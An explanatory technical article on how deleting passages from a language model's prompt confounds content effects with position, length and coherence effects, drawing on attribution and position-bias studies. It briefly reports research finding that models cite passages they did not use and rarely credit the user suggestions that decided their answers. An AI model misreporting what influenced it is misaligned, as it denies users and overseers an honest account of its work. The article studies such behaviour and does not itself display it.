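# Position, length and coherence confounds when passages are deleted from a language model's prompt

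## What does deleting a passage measure, and what else does it change?

A large language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens before it. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the end and repeats the process. In many systems, the prompt contains much more than a question. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component fetches documents that look relevant and puts them in front of the question. Chatbots add the earlier conversation to the prompt before each new reply.

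Here, a passage is any unit of the prompt that can be removed: a sentence, a paragraph, a retrieved document, or an earlier turn of a conversation. People want to know which passage an answer depended on so they can check a claim against its source, remove passages that don't affect the answer, or find the web page with a planted instruction that made the model misbehave. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) gave this task its current name, context attribution, in *ContextCite*. It means assigning each passage a score for how much it influenced a given answer.

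Many systems print citations next to their claims, but a citation can name a passage that the model did not need. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this on six small open models from 2024. They took a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify still contained the original value, so the model had it from its training. The four larger models attached a citation to at least 89% of these claims, about as often as to claims that did come from the passages.

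Newer and much larger models are also poor at reporting what influenced them. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven frontier models factual questions, each with a user's suggested answer, and told the models to name the information they had relied on. When the suggestion had decided the answer, nine of the eleven credited it in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 credited it in 55%, but also in 23% of the cases where it had made no difference. Zhou and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they had also run the simplest form of the deletion test, asking each question four times with the suggestion removed.

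### The deletion score

The more common form needs no new answer. The tester keeps the original answer, feeds it back to the model with and without one passage, and compares the probabilities:

$$\text{deletion score of passage } i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without passage } i, Q)$$

Here R is the model's original response, Q is the question, and C is the context, meaning all the passages together. The expression p(R | C, Q) is the probability that the model produces exactly R when its prompt consists of C and Q. It is the product of the probabilities of R's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum and a ratio of probabilities into a difference. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that the response became half as likely without the passage, and a score of 2.3 means a tenth as likely. Zero means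 no change, and a negative score means that the response became more likely.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, use this formula, also called the leave-one-out score, and note that it requires one run of the model with all passages included, then another for each passage removed. Variants are common. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, divide the difference by the number of tokens in the response so that long responses do not get large scores merely because of their length. Other researchers have the model generate a new answer without the passage and measure the drop in accuracy.

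### The same deletions grade other methods

Running the model once per passage takes a lot of compute, so much of the research on context attribution looks for methods that need less. These methods are usually evaluated by deletion too. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed two measures. The top-k log-probability drop deletes the k passages that a method ranks highest and records how far the log-probability of the answer falls; a larger fall counts as a better method. For k = 1, no method can beat ranking passages by their deletion scores, because the measure is then the deletion score of the top-ranked passage. The linear datamodeling score deletes many random sets of passages and checks whether the method's scores predict the order of the measured probabilities.

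*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the top-k drop as one of its two measures of quality. *AttriBoT* tests whether a fast approximation finds the passages with unusually high deletion scores. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove how few runs of a model are enough to estimate all the leave-one-out values at once, under an assumption about the model's stability.

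Some projects also use deletions as a training signal. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) fits weights to a model's attention heads, the components that pass information from one token to another, so that the heads predict the effects of random deletions. It describes those effects as ground truth for influence. The method in *Jevidence* (2026) learns directly from leave-one-out scores. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for its citations. The reward is the log-probability of a statement given only the cited sentences, minus its log-probability given everything except them. Those two prompts usually differ greatly in length as well as in content.

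An error in the deletion score also distorts the grading of attribution methods. If deleting a passage lowers the probability of the answer partly by disturbing the rest of the prompt, a method that reproduces the disturbance will earn a better grade than one that ignores it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) describe another such error in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. A passage that supports the answer can score near zero when the model can supply the fact without it, and the standard measures cannot be used to detect this because they also rely on deletion.

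### What goes when passage 10 goes

Suppose a prompt has a 3,000-token context, made up of 20 passages of 150 tokens each, followed by a question whose answer is in passage 10. Deleting passage 10 changes the context as follows.

| Part of the prompt | Tokens before | Tokens after | Distance to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages 1–9 | 1–1,350 | 1–1,350 | 150 tokens shorter |
| Passage 10 | 1,351–1,500 | gone | – |
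| Passages 11–20 | 1,501–3,000 | 1,351–2,850 | unchanged |
| Question | from 3,001 | from 2,851 | – |

Deleting passage 10 removes its information, as the tester intended. The content effect is the change in score caused by losing that information.

Deleting passage 10 also shifts the other passages. Passages 11 to 20 move earlier in the prompt, while passages 1 to 9 keep their positions but are now nearer to the question. Any change in the answer caused by these shifts is a position effect. Most current models process a prompt strictly from left to right, so they compute the same results for passages 1 to 9 in both runs and must recompute everything from passage 11 onwards. The AttriBoT software saves about half its computation by storing and reusing such identical results.

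Deleting passage 10 makes the prompt 5% shorter, regardless of what the passage said, and any change in the answer caused by the shorter prompt is a length effect. The deletion also puts passage 11 directly after passage 9. If passage 11 opens with "however", or with a pronoun that refers to a noun in passage 10, the remaining text loses some of its meaning or takes on a false one, and any resulting change in the answer is a coherence effect.

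Deleting a passage in a real prompt can also change numbering and headings. If the remaining passages are renumbered, a citation to "passage 14" now points to different text. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu and colleagues keep every document's identifier fixed for this reason. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treated sentences as the passages in one of their datasets, HotpotQA, whose prompts consist of short titled documents. Removing a document's last remaining sentence also removed its title.

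*ContextCite* states in its main text that it simply removes excluded passages. A footnote calls this a design choice and mentions the alternative of putting placeholder text where the passage stood. An appendix adds that removal can change the meaning of a neighbouring sentence. Plain removal is easy to run on any model and requires no decision about what to put in the gap, which probably explains much of its popularity.

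### Writing the score as a sum

The side effects fit into one line:

$$\text{deletion score} = \text{content} + \text{position} + \text{length} + \text{coherence} + \text{interactions}$$

This equation makes no claim about how a model works. It is always true because the last term is defined as whatever the other four leave over. A score of 1.2 for passage 10 is equally compatible with a content effect of 1.2 and no disturbance, a content effect of 0.3 and a disturbance of 0.9, or a content effect of 2.0 and a disturbance of −0.8 because the shorter prompt happened to help. One deletion gives one equation with five unknowns. Deleting each of the 20 passages in turn gives 20 equations with 100 unknowns, so more deletions of the same kind do not separate the terms.

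Interactions are included because the effects of losing one passage and moving another do not simply add up. Suppose passage 14 also contains the answer, in a less direct form. While passage 10 is present, the model relies little on passage 14, and moving passage 14 by 150 tokens has almost no effect. Once passage 10 is deleted, the answer depends on passage 14, and its position may matter a good deal. Any such effect depends on both the move and the loss of passage 10, so assigning it to "position" or to "content" would be arbitrary.

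A thought experiment shows what it would take to pull the terms apart. Put 150 tokens of filler where passage 10 stood, and call the resulting context C with filler. Then, leaving Q out for brevity,

$$\text{score} = [\log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ with filler})] + [\log p(R \mid C \text{ with filler}) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without passage } 10)]$$

The identity is exact for any filler because the middle terms cancel. In the first bracket, the passage's information is removed while every other passage keeps its position and the prompt keeps its length. In the second, removing the filler closes the gap. But the filler has its own effects, so a different filler would divide the same total differently.

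Some side effects of deletion matter less when the aim is only to rank passages. In the example, every passage has 150 tokens, so each deletion shortens the prompt by the same amount. A length effect that depends on nothing else therefore adds the same constant to all 20 scores and doesn't change the ranking. If the passages differ in length, long ones score higher or lower because they are long. Position effects do not cancel even when all passages are the same length. Deleting passage 1 moves the other 19 towards the start of the prompt, while deleting passage 20 leaves the others in place but brings them closer to the question.

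Length also confounds the ContextCite method, which deletes random sets of passages instead of single ones. It drops each passage with probability one half, repeats this many times, and fits a linear model that predicts the (rescaled) probability of the answer from which passages were present. In the example, an average run would lose ten passages and 1,500 tokens, so each run changes the prompt far more than a single deletion does. Averaging over many random sets smooths out the effects of any one arrangement, but it doesn't remove a steady effect of length. If each missing token lowers the rescaled probability a little, the best-fitting weight for every passage includes the drop caused by losing that passage's tokens.

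### Inflated scores and hidden ones

A confound is a cause other than the one under study that affects the same measurement. Position, length and coherence are confounds when the aim is to measure the effect of a passage's content, and they can raise or lower the score.

The more familiar error is a score that is too high. Passage 3 in the example has no information relevant to the question. Deleting it moves passage 10 from tokens 1,351–1,500 to tokens 1,201–1,350, and if the model finds the answer less readily there, passage 3 receives a positive score for information it never contained. The amount of text deleted can also inflate a score. In *SELD*, a study of what gets lost when software compresses a prompt, Lei and Liu (2026) warn that a detector of missing evidence can look good "simply because removing more text changes more".

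A deletion score understates a passage's importance when deletion removes useful information but also makes the model's task easier. *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (2026) found mostly slight gains from removing irrelevant text, which suggests that deletion does make the task easier. If losing the information in passage 10 adds 1.0 to the score and shortening the prompt subtracts 0.8, the score is 0.2, and a tester with a threshold of 0.5 would call the passage irrelevant.

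Deleting a passage can also change a model's answers very little because the effect of its content is small. Lei and Liu deleted a key sentence from a context and, separately, an equally long sentence that was not key. In 63% to 78% of these pairs, neither deletion changed the answer. But an unchanged answer did not reliably show that the evidence was unimportant. In 6 of 10 pairings of models from different families, key deletions that did not change one model's answer changed the other's more often than the matched deletions did. The content effect is small for the first model because it can fall back on other passages or on a default from its training, so correcting for position or length would not make the effect larger.

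### Two questions

Whether the side effects are errors at all depends on what the tester wants to know.

Deleting a passage can measure what would happen if the passage were absent in use. The experiments in *Bridge Evidence* (2026) do this by deleting one of the ten documents that a search agent sees at some step, giving the agent the remaining nine, and replaying everything from there. If the search had not returned the document, the ones below it would have moved up in the same way, so the effect of those moves belongs in the measurement. (A live search engine would probably fill the free slot with an eleventh document, so "absent" could also mean replaced by the next result.) In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), deleting a model's earlier replies from dialogues about videos raised accuracy in all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 points. An engineer deciding whether to shorten prompts this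 way also needs the total change, including any effects of position and length.

The other question is whether the model used what the passage says, and for this question the side effects of deletion are sources of error. The gain in the video dialogues does not by itself show that the content of the old replies did harm, because deleting them also moved the user's turns closer together and shifted the position numbers that the model attaches to tokens. Replacing the replies with something short also has side effects. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and noted that this changes length along with content.

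Even without side effects, a deletion score would measure how much the answer depends on a passage being there, and an answer can come from a passage without depending on it. Zhou and colleagues say their removal test measures "dependence, not internal reliance". If a suggestion merely reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway, the test counts it as having no influence. Abbas and colleagues compared deletion scores with their own substitution test, which shows whether a value came from the passages or from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the leave-one-out deletion score reached between 0.54 and 0.67 across their six models. They attribute this to the fact that removing a passage withdraws support from every candidate answer at once, whereas a false value forces the model to choose between the passage and its memory.

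For that narrower purpose, the ideal comparison would remove the information in passage 10 and change nothing else. The prompt would still be 3,000 tokens long, every other passage would stay in its place, and the text would still make sense from passage 9 to passage 11. No ordinary edit of the prompt guarantees all of this, because either the later passages move up to close the gap or something else has to fill it.

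## How does deletion move the other passages, and does position still matter?

Deleting passage 10 from the 20-passage prompt moves the ten passages after it closer to the start and the nine before it closer to the question. Whether these moves change the answer depends on how the model represents order and how evenly it uses all parts of a prompt.

### How a transformer represents order

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which store a list of numbers (a vector) for each token and update it layer by layer. Information passes between tokens through attention. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. To update token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each token j. This gives a score a(i, j), which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. The head then turns the scores into weights that add up to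 1:

$$\text{weight}(i,j) = \frac{\exp a(i,j)}{\sum_{\ell \le i} \exp a(i,\ell)}$$

Token i receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

The sum in the denominator stops at token i because the causal mask gives all later tokens a weight of zero, so the model computes the same representations for passages 1 to 9 with or without passage 10. The mask also provides some information about order, since the first token can attend only to itself and the 3,000th can attend to 3,000 tokens. But the plain dot product of a given query and key doesn't depend on the distance between them, so most transformers add a position encoding.

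The usual choice is rotary position encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow in proportion to the token's position. Take one pair with rotation speed g. The query at position i turns by i·g and the key at position j by j·g. If the arrows have lengths |q| and |k| and started with an angle φ between them, they contribute

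$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\varphi + (i-j)\,g\big)$$

to the score. The positions enter only through the distance i − j. Su and colleagues started from this property as a requirement and derived the rotations from it. The full score is the sum of such terms over all pairs, each with its own speed. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

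### What removing L tokens does to the distances

Suppose a tester removes L tokens and the software renumbers the rest, as it normally does. Tokens before the cut keep their position numbers, and tokens after it have theirs reduced by L. For a token i that reads an earlier token j, there are three cases:

| Token i | Token j | Old distance | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the cut | before the cut | i − j | i − j |
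| after the cut | after the cut | i − j | (i − L) − (j − L) = i − j |
| after the cut | before the cut | i − j | (i − L) − j = i − j − L |

Deletion brings two pieces of text closer together only if they are on opposite sides of the cut. The question comes after every passage, so passages before the cut end up L tokens closer to it, while passages after the cut stay the same distance from it. In the example, passages 1 to 9 end up 150 tokens closer to both the question and passages 11 to 20. The later passages get lower position numbers, but rotary encoding uses only the differences between position numbers, so the shift affects these passages only by bringing them closer to the text before the cut.

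A shift of 150 tokens turns the slowest pair by 0.015 radians, which is less than one degree and hardly changes the cosine. The fastest pair turns by 150 radians, almost 24 full circles, and ends at an angle with little relation to the old one. The effect of the shift therefore depends on which pairs the model relies on. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) found in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, mostly used the slow rotations. The fast ones were prominent in a few heads that always attend to a fixed place, such as the previous token. After a deletion, a previous-token head attends to a different token only at the start of passage 11, which now follows passage 9.

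A closer passage does not necessarily get more attention. Su and colleagues presented the decay of attention with distance as a benefit of their method, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, still list it among the causes of position bias. Barbero and colleagues object that the decay appears when all queries and keys are the same constant vector, which is not the case in real models. With random queries and keys, the expected attention score is zero at every distance. They also prove that for any query and any distance, there is a key that gets the most attention at exactly that distance, so a model can learn to attend to distant tokens. A tester can therefore use the derivation to work out which distances change, but not to predict whether the answer becomes more or less likely.

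### Attention sinks, windows and newer designs

The first few tokens of a prompt often attract a large share of the attention regardless of their content. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) reviews this effect, called the attention sink, and work linking it to the advantage of text at the start. Most deletions only bring later tokens closer to the sink. But if passage 1 is deleted and no instruction or start marker comes before the passages, the opening words of passage 2 become the first tokens and may become the sink. Some newer models have a built-in substitute for the sink. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a learned constant in the denominator of the attention weights, which allows the weights on real tokens to add up to much less than 1.

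In many recent models, only some layers attend to the whole prompt. *ZGCM-1* (2026) presents a model in which 27 of the 32 layers have a sliding window, so each token attends only to the latest 128 tokens. In those layers, the question can't attend directly to passages 1 to 9 before or after the deletion, so moving them 150 tokens closer has no direct effect. The deletion does change what roughly the first 127 tokens of passage 11 attend to, because their windows now extend back into passage 9. The longer-range shifts act in the other five layers, which have no window.

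A layer that reads the whole prompt may still ignore some or all distances. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 rotates only part of each query and key and keeps the faster rotations. The unrotated part can match a question to a passage equally well at any distance. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, cite Kimi-K3 as a model whose full-attention layers have no explicit position encoding. Kimi-K3 also has linear-attention layers, which carry forward a running summary of the text. Gates control how much older material stays in this summary based on the content of the intervening tokens, so deleting 150 tokens also removes any fading those tokens caused.

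In *DeepSeek-V4*, absolute position matters again, this time because the model merges the keys and values of each fixed-length block of tokens into a single entry. If the blocks were four tokens long, deleting 150 tokens would regroup all the text after the cut, because 150 is not a multiple of four, while deleting 152 would keep the later groups intact. This regrouping affects even passages whose distance to the question has not changed.

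### How many places does a passage move?

Experiments on position usually measure it in passages instead of tokens. Suppose again that passage 10 of 20 has the answer and a tester deletes one of the others. If the tester deletes one of passages 1 to 9, the answer passage becomes the ninth of 19. If the tester deletes one of passages 11 to 20, it becomes the tenth of 19. On a scale from 0 for the first passage to 1 for the last, the answer passage moves from 0.47 to 0.44 in the first case and to 0.50 in the second.

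ContextCite's random deletions move passage 10 much further. Each passage is kept with probability one half, so in the runs that keep passage 10, an average of 9 × ½ = 4.5 earlier passages also remain. This puts passage 10 at position 5.5 on average, with five passages (750 tokens) between it and the question instead of ten (1,500 tokens). Its position also varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of √(9 × ¼) = 1.5. In about 96% of these runs, passage 10 is between third and eighth.

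Much of this movement averages out when ContextCite fits its weights. The weight for passage 3 reflects the difference between runs with passage 3 and runs without it. The average place of passage 10 differs by exactly one between those two groups, just as in a single deletion. But these prompts have only about ten passages, so one place is a larger share of the prompt than it is after a single deletion.

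### Lost in the middle

The best-known evidence that place matters comes from 2023. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave models 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia extracts of at most 100 tokens each. Exactly one extract contained the answer. The others were distractors, meaning passages that don't help answer the question. The researchers made the task hard by choosing the extracts that a search system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. Then they moved the answer document to different places and counted how often a correct answer appeared in the output. Their 20-document prompts had about 2,950 tokens, nearly the same as the running example. Accuracy in percent, by the place of the answer document among the 20, was:

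| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo got 56.1% right with no documents and 88.3% with only the answer document. With the answer in tenth position among distractors, it did slightly worse than with no documents. The U-shaped relation between position and accuracy persisted when Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors or replaced them with random Wikipedia documents. The size of the effect already varied a lot between models in 2023. The gap between the best and worst positions was 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo but only about 4 for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct.

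The position effect of a single deletion depends more on the slope of the curve than on its full depth. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 3.4 points between the fifth and tenth places, or 0.7 points per place. Between the first and fifth, it lost 18.6 points, an average of 4.7 per place. Much of that loss may have occurred between the first and second places, but nobody tested the second, third or fourth. For this model, deleting one passage could therefore have had a large position effect if it moved the answer document into first place, but a small one if it moved the document up a place in the middle of the prompt.

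The same experiments include a comparison that roughly matches deleting a random half of the passages. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 53.8% when the answer was in the tenth of 20 passages and 61.2% when it was in the fifth of ten. Claude-1.3 scored 56.8% and 58.3%. These gains of 7.4 and 1.5 points combine the change in position with the removal of half the text, so they don't measure the effect of position alone.

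Later tests on models of that generation found different effects of position. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long prompts, extended the analysis to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with the answer near the end of the prompt, and on long inputs they often did better with it in the middle than at the start. With 20 documents, some small models still showed the older pattern. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B scored 72.5% with the answer in the first document, 60.7% with it in the tenth and 64.9% with it in the last.

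### Position effects in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document test on eight newer models, ranging from 1.7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B) to 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek-V4). They used 500 questions in each of four languages and put the answer document in the same five places as the 2023 study. In English, the gap between the best and worst place was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 3.5 for Qwen3-8B, and between 2.1 (GPT-5.2) and 2.8 for the six larger models.

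A gap of 2.1 points is about ten of the 500 questions. Because the gap is between the highest and lowest of five scores, chance alone would produce some gap even if the answer's position had no effect. Most models still did somewhat better with the answer at either end, so a weak U-shape probably remains.

Part of the improvement since 2023 may come from an easier test. Li and colleagues drew the distractors at random from their dataset, whereas the main 2023 experiments used the most relevant ones a search system could find. But the older models still showed the U-shape with random distractors, so the newer models do seem less sensitive to position.

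Reasoning reduces the effect of position further. Results from DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 varied less with position when the models wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and Li and colleagues describe such models as "almost immune to position bias". They also examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In about two thirds of these, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents or to pick out the most relevant one.

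Position can matter more in other languages than in English. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 6.2 points between positions. In multiple-choice tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied with the position of the correct option by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. The items in these tests are short answer options, and each position also has its own letter. Small models also still matter here because much attribution research uses them, including the tests by Abbas and colleagues.

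### Position in realistic retrieval

In both 20-document studies, exactly one document had the answer. Real search results may contain several such documents or none, along with misleading passages. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) compared the two situations in four models from 2024.

Each prompt had five passages, one relevant and four only weakly distracting. Qwen 2.5 7B, the most position-sensitive of the four models, scored 80.8%, 79.0%, 79.2%, 79.9% and 82.7% as the relevant passage moved from first place to fifth, next to the question. Moving the passage one place therefore changed the score by 0.2 to 2.8 points, with the largest change between fourth and fifth place. One place is a quarter of the whole range in a five-passage prompt, so a one-place move probably changes the score less among 20 passages.

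Then they used the top five or ten passages from real search systems and tried several orders, including one that put the highest-ranked passages in the positions where each model performed best. Almost none of these orders did significantly better than random shuffling. For Llama 3.3 70B with five passages from the best search system, accuracy stayed between 74.3% and 75.5% across all five ordering strategies.

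Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to distractors, which also have more effect in favoured positions. They measured how often a passage without the answer led Qwen 2.5 7B to answer instead of abstaining. Strongly misleading passages did so in 36% to 44% of cases at the ends of the prompt and in 28% to 34% in the middle. Good search systems often rank such passages highly, and over 60% of the questions had at least one in the top ten results. An order that favours relevant passages therefore often favours misleading ones as well.

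This is reassuring for deciding whether to sort search results, but less so for interpreting deletion scores. A new order can help some questions and harm others while leaving average accuracy unchanged. A deletion score concerns one answer to one question, so the gains and losses may not cancel.

### How large a position effect could one deletion cause?

The experiments above move the answer passage within a prompt of fixed length, so moving it closer to one end moves it further from the other. Deleting another passage brings the answer passage closer to one end without changing its distance from the other. If a model favours both ends, this should usually help it use the answer passage slightly better, so irrelevant passages should get scores slightly below zero.

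Distractors can reverse the sign of a deleted passage's score. If passage 2 is misleading and a tester deletes passage 1, passage 2 moves into the favoured first place and the correct answer becomes less likely. Passage 1 then gets a positive score although it contained nothing relevant. Cuconasu and colleagues found that when the relevant passage was first or second, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy was about 2.3 points lower with a strong distractor in fifth place than in third. When the relevant passage was fourth, accuracy was 0.8 points higher with the distractor in fifth place.

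For the large current models, the English curves suggest that moving a passage by one position typically changes accuracy by about half a point. GPT-5.2's gap was 2.1 points, and the tested positions were at least four apart. The same calculation gives up to 1.7 points per position for Qwen3-1.7B. These figures are averages between tested positions, so a one-position move at either end could have a larger effect.

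We can compare such figures with a deletion score if we treat accuracy as the probability of the answer. A fall from 0.80 to 0.79 then adds ln(0.80/0.79), or about 0.013, to the score, whereas a passage whose removal halves the probability scores 0.69. On these numbers, a position effect from one deletion would rarely move an important passage from the top of a ranking, but it could easily determine the order of passages with scores close to zero.

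The true effect could be larger than this estimate. The log-probability of an answer can fall considerably while the answer stays correct, so accuracy would not show the change. The score is also summed over the tokens of the response, so a steady loss of 0.005 per token adds up to 0.5 over 100 tokens. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) warns more generally that task scores mix a model's own position bias with task difficulty and context length.

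There is also a theoretical reason to expect some unevenness across positions. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a U-shaped curve for deep transformers with a causal mask, before any training, that describes how strongly a small change to each input token would affect the output. In the paper's experiment, the dip in the middle deepened relative to the end of the prompt over the first 100 training steps. That is very early in training, and a model can be less sensitive to the middle and still find an answer there. But a deletion score responds to small changes in probability, so it may pick up unevenness that accuracy no longer shows.

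The effect of randomly deleting half the passages is harder to judge from these curves, because it moves the answer passage several places at once and also halves the prompt. The 7.4-point gain for GPT-3.5-Turbo could have come largely from the shorter prompt.

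## What does shortening the prompt do by itself?

To isolate the effect of length, an experiment has to change the number of tokens in a prompt without changing the text that the answer depends on. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, did this by padding short problems. They put the evidence, which contains everything needed for the answer, at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text in between.

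The problems came from four tasks: school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), short programming exercises (HumanEval), and VarSum, in which the model adds up three of 50 listed variables. To check that the models could still find the evidence, Du and colleagues separately asked two small open models from 2024 to copy the evidence and question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B copied 97% of the MMLU problems perfectly, with no padding and with 30,000 tokens of essays as padding. Its accuracy on these problems nevertheless fell from 63.2% without the padding to 39.0% with it.

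Essays can distract a model by what they say, so the researchers also padded with whitespace, placed either between the evidence and the question or before both. In a fourth version, they masked the padding so that no other token could attend to it. With 30,000 tokens of padding, accuracy changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Model and task | Accuracy without padding | Essays between | Whitespace between | Whitespace before | Masked, between |
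|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, VarSum | 96–97% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 86–88% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 63% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 57% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral-7B, VarSum | 66–68% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 64–71% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
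| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 54% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | 35% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

Every entry is a loss, but the sizes are uncertain because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once. Mistral's accuracy on unpadded GSM8K problems varied from 64.2% to 70.6% between experiments.

Adding whitespace between the evidence and the question moves them apart, so it adds a position effect to any length effect, while adding it before the evidence keeps that distance constant. Llama's performance dropped much less on VarSum and HumanEval when the whitespace came before the evidence, but about as much on GSM8K and MMLU. In the 20-passage example, where passage 10 has the answer, deleting one of passages 11 to 20 is like removing whitespace between the evidence and the question, and deleting one of passages 1 to 9 is like removing whitespace before the evidence.

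The losses did not always grow with length. With whitespace in front, Llama lost 12.1 points on MMLU at 7,500 tokens, 15.6 at 15,000 and 19.4 at 30,000, but on GSM8K it lost 5.6, 8.1 and 7.1 points at the same lengths.

### What the masked tokens measured

The masked runs look like the cleanest test of length, since the model can't read the padding at all. The losses by number of masked tokens were:

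| Model and task | Accuracy without padding | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 86.1% | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.3 | −19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 62.8% | −11.3 | −15.9 | −15.5 | −21.1 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 64.5% | −2.1 | −4.8 | −8.2 | −15.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 53.8% | −4.7 | −7.5 | −11.0 | −11.8 |

But masked padding still takes up position numbers, so the question attends to the same text as in the short prompt, but from up to 30,000 positions further away. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, confirmed on a Llama model that masking the padding gives the same result as deleting it and raising the position numbers of everything after it. The losses seen with masked padding are therefore position effects, caused by a gap much larger than any that deleting one passage would close.

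Liu reproduced the losses on MMLU with two other open models, then compared masking neutral text with leaving it visible. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", surrounded by random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, and the model had to supply the code. With about 32,000 tokens of neutral text visible, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96% to 99% of the time. Masking the same text lowered accuracy to between 48% and 54%. Liu attributes the drop to long gaps in the position numbers, which models never encounter in training.

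Whitespace may not be a fair test of length either. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without padding. When the prompt was padded to 4,096 tokens, it scored 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with whitespace. Some of the losses that Du and colleagues measured with whitespace could come from how unusual thousands of blanks in a row are. Their finding that padding hurts small models still stands, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of padding.

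Liu found a much larger drop in accuracy when the surrounding text contained statements in the same format as the evidence, some of which gave a different code for the same word. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. A likely reason is that attention weights add up to 1, so every extra token takes some attention away from the evidence, but a token with a low score takes almost none.

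Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured these scores in the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that find relevant text. Tokens of a repeated filler sentence scored 7 to 10 below those of the answer passage. Tokens of passages on the same topic as the question, but without the answer, scored only 2 to 3 below. These gaps can be applied to the 3,000-token example if we assume they hold there and ignore the question's own tokens. If the other 19 passages are on topic, with a gap of 2.5, passage 10 gets 150/(150 + 2,850 × e^−2.5), or 39.1% of the attention, and deleting one of them raises this to 40.4%. If they are plain filler, with a gap of 8.5, passage 10 already gets 99.6%, so deleting one barely changes its share.

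### Larger and newer models

Du and colleagues also tested three closed models with whitespace between the evidence and the question. The losses were smaller and less consistent. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval and 1.0 on MMLU, and it made no errors on VarSum at any length. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K and lost 3.9 on MMLU. On HumanEval, Gemini lost 11.0 points at 7,500 tokens but 1.8 at 30,000.

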